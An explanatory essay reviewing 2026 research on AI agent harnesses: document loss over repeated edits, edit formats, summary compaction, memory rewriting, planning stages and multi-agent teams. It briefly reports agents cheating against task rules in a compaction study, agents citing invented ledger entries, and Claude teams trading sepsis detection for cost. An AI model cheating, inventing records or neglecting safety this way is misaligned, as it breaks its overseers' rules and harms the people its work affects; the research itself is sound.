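*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits. It has 310 sets of real files from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The documents to edit are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and each comes with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edits don't require.

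Every edit has a second instruction that reverses it. In one example, the model must split the ledger of the non-profit Hack Club into separate files by expense category. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model must merge those files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. But if the model omits a payment while splitting the ledger, the merge cannot restore it.

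A full run has ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions. After each round trip, a program parses the document and compares its contents with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot, while writing the 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect.

The score measures how much of the document survives, not how well the model made each edit, so a model could score well by barely changing it. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 steps. In 93.8 percent of them, the tested model had carried out the instruction at least partly. About a sixth of the steps were carried out only partly, which probably made them easier to reverse and raised the scores a little.

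All 19 models lost content over 20 interactions, about half of it on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved the most, at 80.9 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.1 and GPT-5.4 at 71.5. The main exception was Python files, which 17 of the 19 models preserved essentially intact.

### How the losses add up

GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3 percent of the content after one round trip. If it had kept the same share of what remained on each of the ten trips, it would have ended with

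0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56,

or 56 percent. The actual figure of 71.5 percent shows that the loss slowed. GPT-5.4 lost 20.6 points in the first ten interactions and only 7.9 in the next ten.

Part of the reason is that most of the documents have fewer than ten different edits, so the later round trips reuse earlier ones. Laban and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which the model repeated a single edit ten times. GPT-5.4 preserved 87.1 percent, compared with 66.9 percent when the edits varied. Someone who makes a new kind of request each time might therefore see losses closer to the constant-rate prediction. The loss continued in longer runs, and GPT-5.4 had preserved 58.7 percent after 100 interactions.

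Most of the damage came from occasional large failures, although the averages look like a steady decline. Round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points account for 81 percent of GPT-5.4's losses, and about 45 percent of its runs had no such drop. A user who finds the first few edits perfect has therefore learned little about whether the next ten will be accurate.

The better models' errors may also be harder to spot. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano mostly deleted content, which makes a document visibly shorter. The Claude 4.6 models mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it.

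### Why the tools made things worse

In the main experiment, the model received all the files in its prompt and wrote out the edited versions. Laban and colleagues then gave four models a simple harness with tools to read a file, write a complete file, delete a file and run Python code, but not to search and replace text. The table shows how much of the content each model preserved after 20 interactions.

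| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Difference (points) | Edits made only by running code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | −3.2 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | −2.7 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | −8.4 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | −9.1 | 10 |

Agents with tools scored about 6 points lower on average. Laban and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the agents processed two to five times as much input text. They also point out that the models often rewrote files instead of running code, so they missed much of the tools' benefit. Few of the edits can be made with a short program alone, because they require judgments such as which category a payment belongs to.

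The extra input is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the input total counts the same text again each time the harness resends it. The agents made roughly 8 to 12 tool calls per edit. If each required a separate model call, the average context was about a quarter to a half as long as the single prompt in the version without tools.

The agents also had an advantage because they saw only the names of the unneeded files and opened less than a quarter of them, while the models without tools received all of them in full. When Laban and colleagues removed those files from the version without tools, GPT-5.4 preserved 77.8 percent instead of 71.5. Against that baseline, the average loss with tools is 12 points instead of 6. The actual loss from the harness is probably between the two.

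The models without tools also rewrote every file, so the preference for rewriting explains why the tools helped little, but not why they made results worse. After the first round trip, GPT-5.4 scored 5.1 points lower with tools than without, and from then on it lost content at about the same rate either way. GPT-4.1 with tools fell further behind as the run went on.

### Tests with better harnesses

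Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* clarifies that the researchers used a simplified harness, which doesn't represent products built for a particular kind of work. It adds that Python files lost less than 1 percent on average, and that production systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. The last claim is plausible, but the researchers did not report testing such a system on DELEGATE-52.

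Other tests with more realistic tools still find damage. *DocOps* (2026) compares several harnesses and reports that agents often made the requested change but broke formulas, styles or bookmarks elsewhere in the document. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word edits, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to combine several edits in one document. Scores from these two benchmarks are not comparable with DELEGATE-52 scores.

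*PatchWrite* (2026) tests the kind of safeguard that Microsoft has in mind. When an agent corrects a scientific manuscript, the harness lets it change only a limited range of lines, and accepts the change only if the manuscript still compiles and passes a check against recorded evidence. In a test with known correct edits, this restriction kept the rest of the manuscript intact, while rewriting the whole section did not. When a model wrote the edits for the same 192 jobs, 84.9 percent of the accepted edits fully fixed the fault, so some passed the checks without fully fixing it.

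### Putting an edit in the right place

The harness needs the location of each change. In a search-and-replace edit, like the one that repaired primes.py, the model quotes the old text and supplies the replacement. In a line-based edit, the model gives line numbers instead. In a unified diff, a standard format for code changes, it gives line numbers and a few unchanged lines from around the edit.

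In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested how safely harnesses apply these formats, using 640 known-correct edits to 224 Python files. All the formats below worked perfectly on unchanged files. Althoubi then shifted some lines or changed the indentation before applying each edit, as could happen if a file changed after the agent read it.

| Edit format | Applied correctly (%) | Wrong, with no error message (%) |
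|---|---|---|
| Search and replace, exact match | 17.6 | 0 |
| Search and replace, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1 | 0 |
| Search and replace, approximate match | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6 | 0 |
| Line numbers | 0 | 99.1 |

If a file has gained one line near the top, an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 overwrites the wrong text and still reports success. Exact matching rarely succeeds on a changed file, but it fails safely, with an error that lets the model retry. Approximate matching seems the best compromise for single-part edits, but it silently put 39 percent of edits with several parts in the wrong place.

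Guessing which passage to edit when several match exactly is also risky. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested a harness that always replaces the first match, and it got 11 of 97 edits wrong. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* uses "intent-execution gap" for mismatches between the edit a model intends and the one the harness makes. Amazon's harness requests more surrounding text when a match isn't unique. After each successful edit, it shows the model which lines changed, so the model doesn't have to rely on an outdated copy of the file. The Amazon team reports good benchmark results for the whole harness but no separate figures for these two features.

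Models can also get the edit wrong. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports that models were much less accurate when they wrote unified diffs than when they rewrote the whole file, even if the code they saw had numbered lines. The patching program in that study followed the line numbers without checking the surrounding text, so if a model miscounted lines, the edit went in the wrong place. Althoubi's patching program did check the surrounding text, and it never silently misplaced a unified diff. The safety of the format can therefore depend on the harness.

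The best editing format also depends on the task. *SWE-Edit* (2026) recommends search and replace for small changes and whole-file rewriting for complex restructuring, although rewriting long files is expensive and error-prone. In *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), a model trained to make step-by-step edits to mobile app code did much worse than one trained to write the result directly.

A search-and-replace tool would probably not have helped much with the Hack Club ledger, because splitting the ledger moves every entry. It would be better for the model to assign each payment to a category and then write a program that copies the entries into the right files, so that it doesn't have to retype the amounts. GPT-5.4 could have worked this way in DELEGATE-52, but it relied on code alone for fewer than half of its edits.

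### Summaries of summaries

Agents also rewrite the records of their own work. When a harness compacts a long history, the new summary usually replaces everything before it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that each summary is then the only record of that history and part of the input to the next summary. If one summary omits a detail, later ones can't restore it unless the detail comes up again or the agent finds it elsewhere.

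Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), using OpenCode on long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They triggered compaction, in which the model summarises its history, at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models did this 15 to 28 times per run on average.

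The setting did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on reproducing papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects.

After each summary, the agents could recover most of what they needed from their files on disk, but the task's rules were not stored there. For the program-rebuilding tasks, the first message prohibited copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit request for such constraints, on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

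Some of that increase may come from which models summarised most often. Claude omitted about half a rule per summary on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The missing rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

The pattern was similar in 44 real programming sessions, where users gave 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work, and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would miss most of these losses.

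A simple precaution is to repeat the user's original instructions word for word after every summary. That would have kept the three rules in context, but it wouldn't protect instructions the user adds later. Another precaution, saving the full history to a file, did not raise any model's scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

### Rewriting what an agent has learned

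Some harnesses keep a memory of lessons from past tasks, which the model revises as it completes new ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested such a memory on ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver must work out a rule from examples. They chose 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without a memory. The model then built its memory with the correct solutions available at every step.

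GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5 percent without the memory, 55.1 percent after one pass through the material and 38.5 percent after ten passes. The choice of puzzles favours the version without the memory, because the model had already solved all of them without it. But that can't explain the drop of almost 17 points between the first pass and the tenth.

The damage depended on how the model updated its memory. In a test on a smaller set of puzzles, GPT-5.4 still solved all 19 after 50 rounds of refreshing its lessons when it wrote them from the whole set at once. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its score fell to 53 percent by the tenth round.

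In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could see or change during each update.

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only adds lessons, and can see the old ones | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never rewrites them | 64.0 |
| Only adds lessons, and cannot see the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keeps the original records and writes no lessons | 76.6 |

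Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but judging by their figures, the influence of earlier lessons on new ones seems to matter more. The gap between rewriting and keeping the original records is 33.4 points. Preventing rewriting recovers 6.8 of them, hiding the old lessons recovers another 20.0, and the remaining 6.6 are lost when the model first turns a record into a lesson. Making these changes in a different order might divide the total differently. Still, a faulty lesson seems to do much of its harm by shaping later lessons.

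Newer models managing their own memory in OpenCode had mixed results. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 10 points lower than with no memory, GLM 5.2 scored the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 8 points higher. All four had done better at some earlier point, although picking the best of several scores exaggerates the later decline. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so context length was not the main problem.

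Keeping the original records worked well here but did not help in the compaction study. The tasks were very different, but so was how the agents accessed the records. Zhang and colleagues put them in the model's context, while Salle and colleagues saved them to a file that the agent had to decide to open. Records in the context are harder to overlook, but the context can hold only a limited number of them.

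### Separating the tool, the format and the model

Researchers could find out what causes the losses in DELEGATE-52 by changing one thing at a time. To measure the effect of tool calls alone, they could compare the version without tools to a harness that can only write complete files, with the same documents in both prompts. The model would regenerate every file in both versions, so any difference would come from having to make a tool call.

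Researchers could measure the effect of the edit format by keeping the harness the same and replacing the writing tool, first with search and replace, then with code that moves text without retyping it. They would need to score small corrections and large reorganisations separately, because one format is unlikely to suit both.

The model's share of the errors is harder to measure because a round-trip score doesn't show which step went wrong. The researchers could record every edit the model requests and check whether it would produce the right document if applied correctly. The model caused the error if the requested edit is wrong, and the harness caused it if the edit is right but the saved file is wrong.

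Researchers could also ask the model to return each file unchanged. Any loss would then be a copying error, which better edit tools could prevent. If the model copied files perfectly but still lost entries when sorting them into categories, changing the edit format would help little. The existing results don't show whether copying or sorting is the more likely cause. The losses are concentrated in a few large failures, which don't look like scattered typing mistakes but could still occur if the model skipped a whole block while copying.

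## Do plans, checks and extra agents help or over-constrain?

Many harnesses also control how the agent works. A planner may split the task into steps, a gate may hold back an unfinished answer, and a manager agent may divide the job among several others. Most of these additions change what the agent does next without giving it new abilities, so they help only when the resulting action is better than what the model would have chosen alone.

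### A plan as a chain of stages

In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of when this kind of control backfires. A harness divides a task into T stages. A run is recoverable after a stage if some way of continuing still leads to the right answer. To succeed, the run has to stay recoverable through every stage, so

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

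where p_t is the chance that the run is still recoverable after stage t, given that it was recoverable until then. Each extra stage multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1, so it is worth having only if it makes the rest of the work more reliable.

A stage is unreliable if it requires an amount of progress that the agent cannot deliver. Say the stage requires progress ℓ and the harness allows M steps. After m steps, the agent can reliably reach a certain range of progress, and d_m is the distance from ℓ to that range. The tolerance ε is how far the agent may miss the milestone, and σ_m is the random variation in its progress. The mismatch for the stage is

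ρ = the smallest value, for m from 1 to M, of max(0, d_m − ε)² / 2σ_m²,

and the whole run can do no better than

P(success) ≤ exp(−Σ [η_t + max(0, ρ_t − log M_t)]).

The term η_t is a fixed penalty for moving from one stage to the next, and it applies even if the stage is the right size. The other term penalizes stages of the wrong size. Allowing more steps reduces this second penalty, but only slowly.

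Adding detail to a plan can make it worse and then better again. Suppose a task needs 100 units of progress, one step advances 8 to 12 units, and each stage allows up to two steps. The agent can then cover either 8 to 12 units or 16 to 24 units in a stage. Five stages of 20 units fit these ranges, and so do ten stages of 10. Seven stages of about 14 do not, because each needs more than one step and less than two. Two stages of 50 are too long to finish in two steps, and twenty stages of 5 are so short that a single step overshoots the milestone.

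Suppose a step averages 8 units, but each stage calls for 5, with a tolerance of 1 unit. If steps vary by 1 unit, the mismatch per stage is (3 − 1)²/2, or 2. Subtracting log 2 leaves a penalty of about 1.3, so each stage has at most a 27 percent chance of success, and twenty successes in a row are practically impossible. The formula gives only an upper limit, which can be far above the actual chance of success. If steps vary by 2 units, the mismatch falls to 0.5 and the penalty disappears, but a step would still land within 1 unit of 5 only about 14 percent of the time.

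### Guidance and where to stop planning

A harness can also steer the agent within a stage, for example with rules in the prompt that make some actions more likely. Wang and colleagues define the retention gap as

Γ = log(average weight on recoverable actions) − log(average weight on the others),

where the weights measure how strongly the guidance favours each course of action. The log-odds of staying recoverable with guidance are the log-odds without it plus Γ. If an agent stays recoverable 80 percent of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. Guidance that favours good actions by a factor of two raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. Guidance that favours bad ones by the same factor lowers them to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

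This nearly restates the idea that guidance helps if it favours helpful actions, and a developer rarely knows in advance which actions those are. Wang and colleagues also argue that strengthening guidance amplifies its existing effect, but that doesn't follow from the formula. For example, a rule asking for detail might favour sound answers over most bad ones, but most strongly favour a rare kind of bad answer that is full of invented details. That rule would help when applied mildly but hurt when applied strongly.

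Their most practical idea is the partial harness, which plans only the first few stages and leaves the rest to the agent. If c is the negative logarithm of a planned stage's reliability, and κ is the same quantity for the agent finishing the remaining work alone, then planning m stages of size s in a task of size L gives

−log P(success) = m × c + κ(L − ms).

The next stage is worth planning only if it reduces κ by more than c. In the invented example below, each planned stage succeeds 90 percent of the time.

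| Stages planned | Planned part succeeds (%) | Agent finishes the rest alone (%) | Whole task succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 90 | 65 | 59 |
| 2 | 81 | 80 | 65 |
| 3 | 73 | 88 | 64 |
| 4 | 66 | 94 | 62 |
| 5 | 59 | 100 | 59 |

A plan for only the first two stages works better than a full plan, which works better than no plan. A stronger agent would need less planning. If it could complete the whole task without a plan 80 percent of the time, and the remaining stages 86 percent of the time once the first was done, planning even the first stage would lower its success rate to 77 percent.

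### Testing the theory

Wang and colleagues first tested the theory on a simulated task in which an agent has to reach 100 by adding random whole numbers. Three agents with average steps of 6, 8 and 10 each did best with a different number of stages. Partial plans worked best at an intermediate length, which was shorter for stronger agents. Part of this result comes from the simulation's rule that an agent fails if it overshoots a milestone by more than 2. That rule is unlike programming, where reaching two milestones at once usually just means the work is ahead of schedule.

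For a more realistic test, one model wrote plans of one to ten steps for 32 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and another model, GLM-5, attempted each task once with each plan. The pass rate was highest with six steps. With only 32 attempts per plan length, each rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so six steps could have come out highest by chance. GLM-5 received the whole plan at once, with no separate limit on each stage, so the experiment tests the length of written advice more than the theory's enforced stages. Every condition had a plan, so the results can't show whether a six-step plan is better than no plan.

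In the test of guidance, a model described charts from incomplete data, with up to ten added rules. With general rules on how to analyse a chart, the share of answers containing unsupported claims rose from 20 percent to nearly 90 percent as the number of rules increased. With rules against unsupported claims, the share stayed near 35 percent. Each number of rules was tested with only about 18 answers, but a 70-point rise is too large to be noise. The rules against unsupported claims evidently prevented this rise but reduced such claims little, if at all.

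The evidence for partial harnesses on real work comes from a single Terminal-Bench task about scheduling requests to a language model. The agent finished the task when given only the first three steps of a plan, but when given all ten, it kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished. GLM-5 solves this task about 80 percent of the time on the official leaderboard, so one success with a short plan is unsurprising. The failure with the full plan is more interesting, but it is also only one run.

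Some of the theory's assumptions are doubtful too. An agent working on code can usually restore the files and start again, so almost any state is recoverable in principle. The product of stages is still correct, but nearly all the risk falls on the last stage, so the formula no longer helps to find which stage is at fault. The rule for partial harnesses assumes that planning later stages doesn't affect earlier ones, which is unlikely if the whole plan is in the prompt from the start. Wang and colleagues recommend testing plans of several lengths directly when this assumption fails.

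### Removing one component at a time

Removing components gives stronger evidence than these tests. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied two small Qwen models that plan multi-day trips. A program scored each plan from 0 to 1. The starting harness had a ledger for recording the state of the work, a midway checkpoint, an exit gate before submission, and four hard blocks on certain actions. Another model then revised this harness over several rounds, adding a file of lessons and, for the smaller Qwen model, three new tools. The table shows how the score on 72 new tasks changed when the researchers removed each part.

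| Removed | Qwen3.5-9B (full score 0.438) | Qwen3.5-4B (full score 0.314) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | +0.002 | +0.016 |
| Hard blocks | −0.005 | not tested |
| Exit gate | −0.028 | −0.077 |
| Lessons | −0.076 | −0.120 |
| Ledger | −0.145 (with gate and checkpoint) | −0.060 |
| Added tools | none to remove | −0.090 |
| Everything | −0.092 | −0.183 |

Differences below 0.035 are within noise for the 9B model, as are differences below 0.05 for the 4B model, which mostly had fewer runs. The results clearly support providing structure through the lessons and tools. They also support removing the checkpoint and hard blocks, since the agent did just as well without them.

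Removing only the ledger hurt the 9B model more than removing the whole harness. The model scored 0.292 with the lessons but no ledger, and 0.346 with no harness. With the ledger but no lessons, it scored 0.362, which is not measurably better than with no harness. Only the combination helped, so a developer who tested either component without the other would have removed both. When the ledger was missing, 61 of 95 final plans still cited entries in it, all of them invented, which suggests that the lessons had taught the agent to rely on it.

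The exit gate was the only form of enforcement that seemed to help. Without it, the 4B model submitted a usable plan on 73 percent of the new tasks, down from 88 percent. But removing the gate made no measurable difference on the 48 tasks used for development, so the benefit may depend on the tasks.

Optional checks can also fail because the agent never runs them. The revising model wrote tools for the 9B model, including one to validate hotel locations, but the agent never called them. Its tools for the 4B model included one that checks whether a plan is complete, and the round that added it raised the score by 0.039, the second-largest gain of any round.

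### A controller for scientific experiments

Enforcement did much better in *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI*, by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026). In NewtonBench, an agent has at most 12 turns to discover a physical law by running simulated experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new harness for each of 292 problems, guided by lessons from earlier ones. The researchers then reran the same harnesses either without the controller, which governs the order of the work and which tools are visible, or without the added memory and context rules.

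| Model | Basic harness (%) | Full added harness (%) | Without controller (%) | Without memory and context rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 55.5 | 68.8 | 55.5 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 54.1 | 63.7 | 58.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.4 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 54.1 |

Removing the controller lowered Gemini's score by 13.36 points, Qwen's by 4.79 and GPT-OSS's by 1.03, though only Gemini's loss is statistically distinguishable from zero. Gemini fell back to its score in the basic harness, so the controller accounts for its whole gain. GPT-OSS kept nearly all of its gain without the controller. It scored 3.42 points higher without the memory and context rules, although that difference could be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote different controllers for different models and problems, so the three losses from removing the controller don't measure the effect of the same component.

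The lessons also made agents more likely to submit a valid answer. Harnesses that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote without lessons left 394 of 876 runs with no valid answer, and the lessons cut that to 254. Correct answers rose from 439 to 535, and valid but wrong ones from 43 to 87. Like the exit gate for the small Qwen model, much of this structure seems to help agents that would otherwise run out of turns or forget to submit, so an agent that reliably finishes has less to gain from it.

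### One agent or several

Splitting a job among agents usually takes more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts. Single agents and teams had the same cap on total reasoning tokens, and each team's budget was divided among its agents. The table gives average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions.

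| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent (%) | Planner with workers in sequence (%) | Debate (%) | Four specialised roles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

With 100 tokens, the models hardly reason. Most of the teams' lead at 100 tokens comes from two Gemini models, and the researchers could only estimate how many reasoning tokens those two used. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent scores higher than every team. With 10,000, the teams that use debate or specialised roles score nearly as well as the single agent. The team with a planner and workers still scores about four points lower, which favours removing that structure for these questions.

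Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. A message that one agent writes for another cannot contain more information about the answer than the text the first agent read. An agent that makes perfect use of the full text can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the message. In practice, the team also lost information it already had. Among 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23 had the right answer in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

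Real models don't make perfect use of their context, so a team could still do better than a single agent when the text is hard to use. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the tokens in the context with random ones, the planner and workers did better than the single agent. The single agent stayed ahead when they instead added irrelevant sentences, a problem much closer to what working agents encounter.

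### Discussion and voting

Several agents may also look better than one because they make several attempts. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalysed nine studies that compare single agents with teams. Teams beat a single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine its answers, usually by majority vote. Across 474 comparisons in which the single model combined several answers or had the same budget as the team, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so this average may not be typical of the field.

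One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues (2025), gives an especially clear example of discussion losing some of the benefit of extra attempts. A single run averaged 67.0 percent accuracy. When five agents answered independently and then debated, accuracy rose to 71.5 percent, but a majority vote on their opening answers, before any debate, would have scored 74.7 percent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple formula for when this happens. If a fraction p of the agents are right, a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability a, and it misleads a right one with probability b, then accuracy changes by

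(1 − p)a − pb.

Discussion lowers accuracy when p, the agents' initial accuracy, is greater than a/(a + b), where a is the share of wrong agents it corrects and b is the share of right agents it misleads. For example, if discussion corrects 30 percent of wrong agents and misleads 10 percent of right ones, it lowers accuracy for agents that start out more than 75 percent accurate. Dastidar's formula for checking finished work has the same form, because a check also helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Discussion and checking are therefore more likely to hurt agents that are already accurate, since fewer of their answers need fixing and more can be spoiled.

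In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.7 percent on 250 difficult questions. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1 percent and used almost 30 percent fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. However, all five debaters agreed on a wrong answer 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers. A harness that treats agreement among its agents as a sign of accuracy would therefore accept wrong answers much more often after a debate.

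Discussion should be most useful when each agent has different evidence, so the experiment also included a task that split the evidence among five agents. The agents chose the right option 18.2 percent of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. A single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5 percent and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, and a stronger one might share evidence better. But if one agent can read all the evidence, splitting it adds the problem of sharing it through discussion.

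### Teams that use tools

The case for teams is stronger when agents can work on parts of a task separately. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, with the same tools and matched computation. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent, in relative terms. On web research, agents that communicated directly with one another scored 9.2 percent higher. On planning in a game where each step depends on the previous ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower.

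Teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks, as the formula for discussion suggests. Teams also did worse on tasks with many tools. Kim and colleagues attribute this to dividing a fixed budget among agents, which leaves each too little to use the tools properly. Their statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in scores, so the 45 percent figure is a rough guide.

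Their results also support using a coordinator when agents work as a team. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and the harness just combined their outputs, but 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work first. The check is valuable here, although much of what it catches results from using a team in the first place.

### Agents in teams check less

A team can also miss problems that any of its members would have caught alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, even with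 no false alarms. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

A single agent favoured safety much more than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With the team, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for Mythos Preview, 36 lower for Opus 4.7 and 35 lower for Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points lower for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. These differences reflect judgement more than skill, since a program that catches fewer cases also costs less. The team had more agents and the budgets were not matched, so the comparison shows the effect of the whole arrangement.

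The researchers had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often, and mostly kept to their own part of the code. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The model reading the records knew how each run had turned out, which might have influenced its notes, although it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender, these behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

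Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most dependable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Together these raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team. Putting a programmer in charge of safety raised it by 26 points on its own, and about three quarters of that gain came from agents testing more, noticing harm more often and, above all, trying more often to fix it. The document alone raised the score by 15 points without leading to more testing, apparently by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the code.

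## Does the loss disappear as models improve?

In the test with sepsis patients, working in a team hurt the most capable Claude model the most and two weaker ones very little. This fits some engineers' expectation that stronger models need less structure, so a harness built for an older model becomes a burden. Others expect the burden to fade as models improve, because a stronger model should also choose tools better and be harder to mislead with a bad result. Both groups can be right, but about different components.

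The formula for discussion among agents, (1 − p)a − pb, applies to any component and can express what each side assumes. Here p is the share of tasks a model solves without the component, a is the share of failures the component turns into successes, and b is the share of successes it turns into failures. If a stays at 30 percent and b at 10 percent, a component that adds 10 points for a model that solves half its tasks lowers the score by 6 points for one that solves 90 percent. If b falls to 2 percent for the stronger model, the component adds about 1 point instead.

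The formula also explains why benchmarks that models have nearly mastered can mislead. No component can add more than 1 − p, so gains shrink as scores approach 100 percent, even if the component would help just as much as before on harder tasks.

### The same tools with a weaker and a stronger model

In *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-5-mini on 15 benchmarks, including visual puzzles, mathematics, medicine and GAIA. They used two agent designs, each with either an existing set of 13 tools or OpenTools, their own collection of 42. The table shows the change in average score compared with answering without tools.

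| Agent | Tools | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | Existing set | +7.1 | +0.7 |
| Plain loop | OpenTools | +16.1 | +4.6 |
| Planner and executor | Existing set | +3.7 | −2.4 |
| Planner and executor | OpenTools | +13.8 | +2.3 |

Tools raised the average score of the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, every time, but the older tool set lowered the average of the stronger model, GPT-5-mini, in one design. That drop would have been larger without GAIA, a benchmark that requires looking things up, where GPT-5-mini's score rose from 21 to 46 percent with the same tools and design. On the other 14 benchmarks, its average fell by about 4 points, while GPT-4o-mini's rose by about 4.

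The formula predicts this when a stronger model has more right answers to lose. GPT-5-mini's loss on those 14 benchmarks disappeared with OpenTools, so better tools were enough to fix it. However, both models are now well behind the best available, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

### More instructions for six models

*It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested whether stronger models need less structure, using 24 small tasks on an invented set of files. Six models attempted each task once with each of three prompts, for a total of 432 runs. The light prompt had two lines. The balanced prompt added a four-step procedure and a list of files the model could change. The strict prompt had six stages, from preparation to a final report, with criteria for success and instructions for checking the work.

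The models had no tools. Every prompt contained all the files, and a program applied the edits the model wrote. The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra instructions, not of tools. The table shows how many of the 24 tasks each model solved.

| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23 | 23 | 21 |
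| Gemma 4, 2B | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 4 | 1 | 5 |

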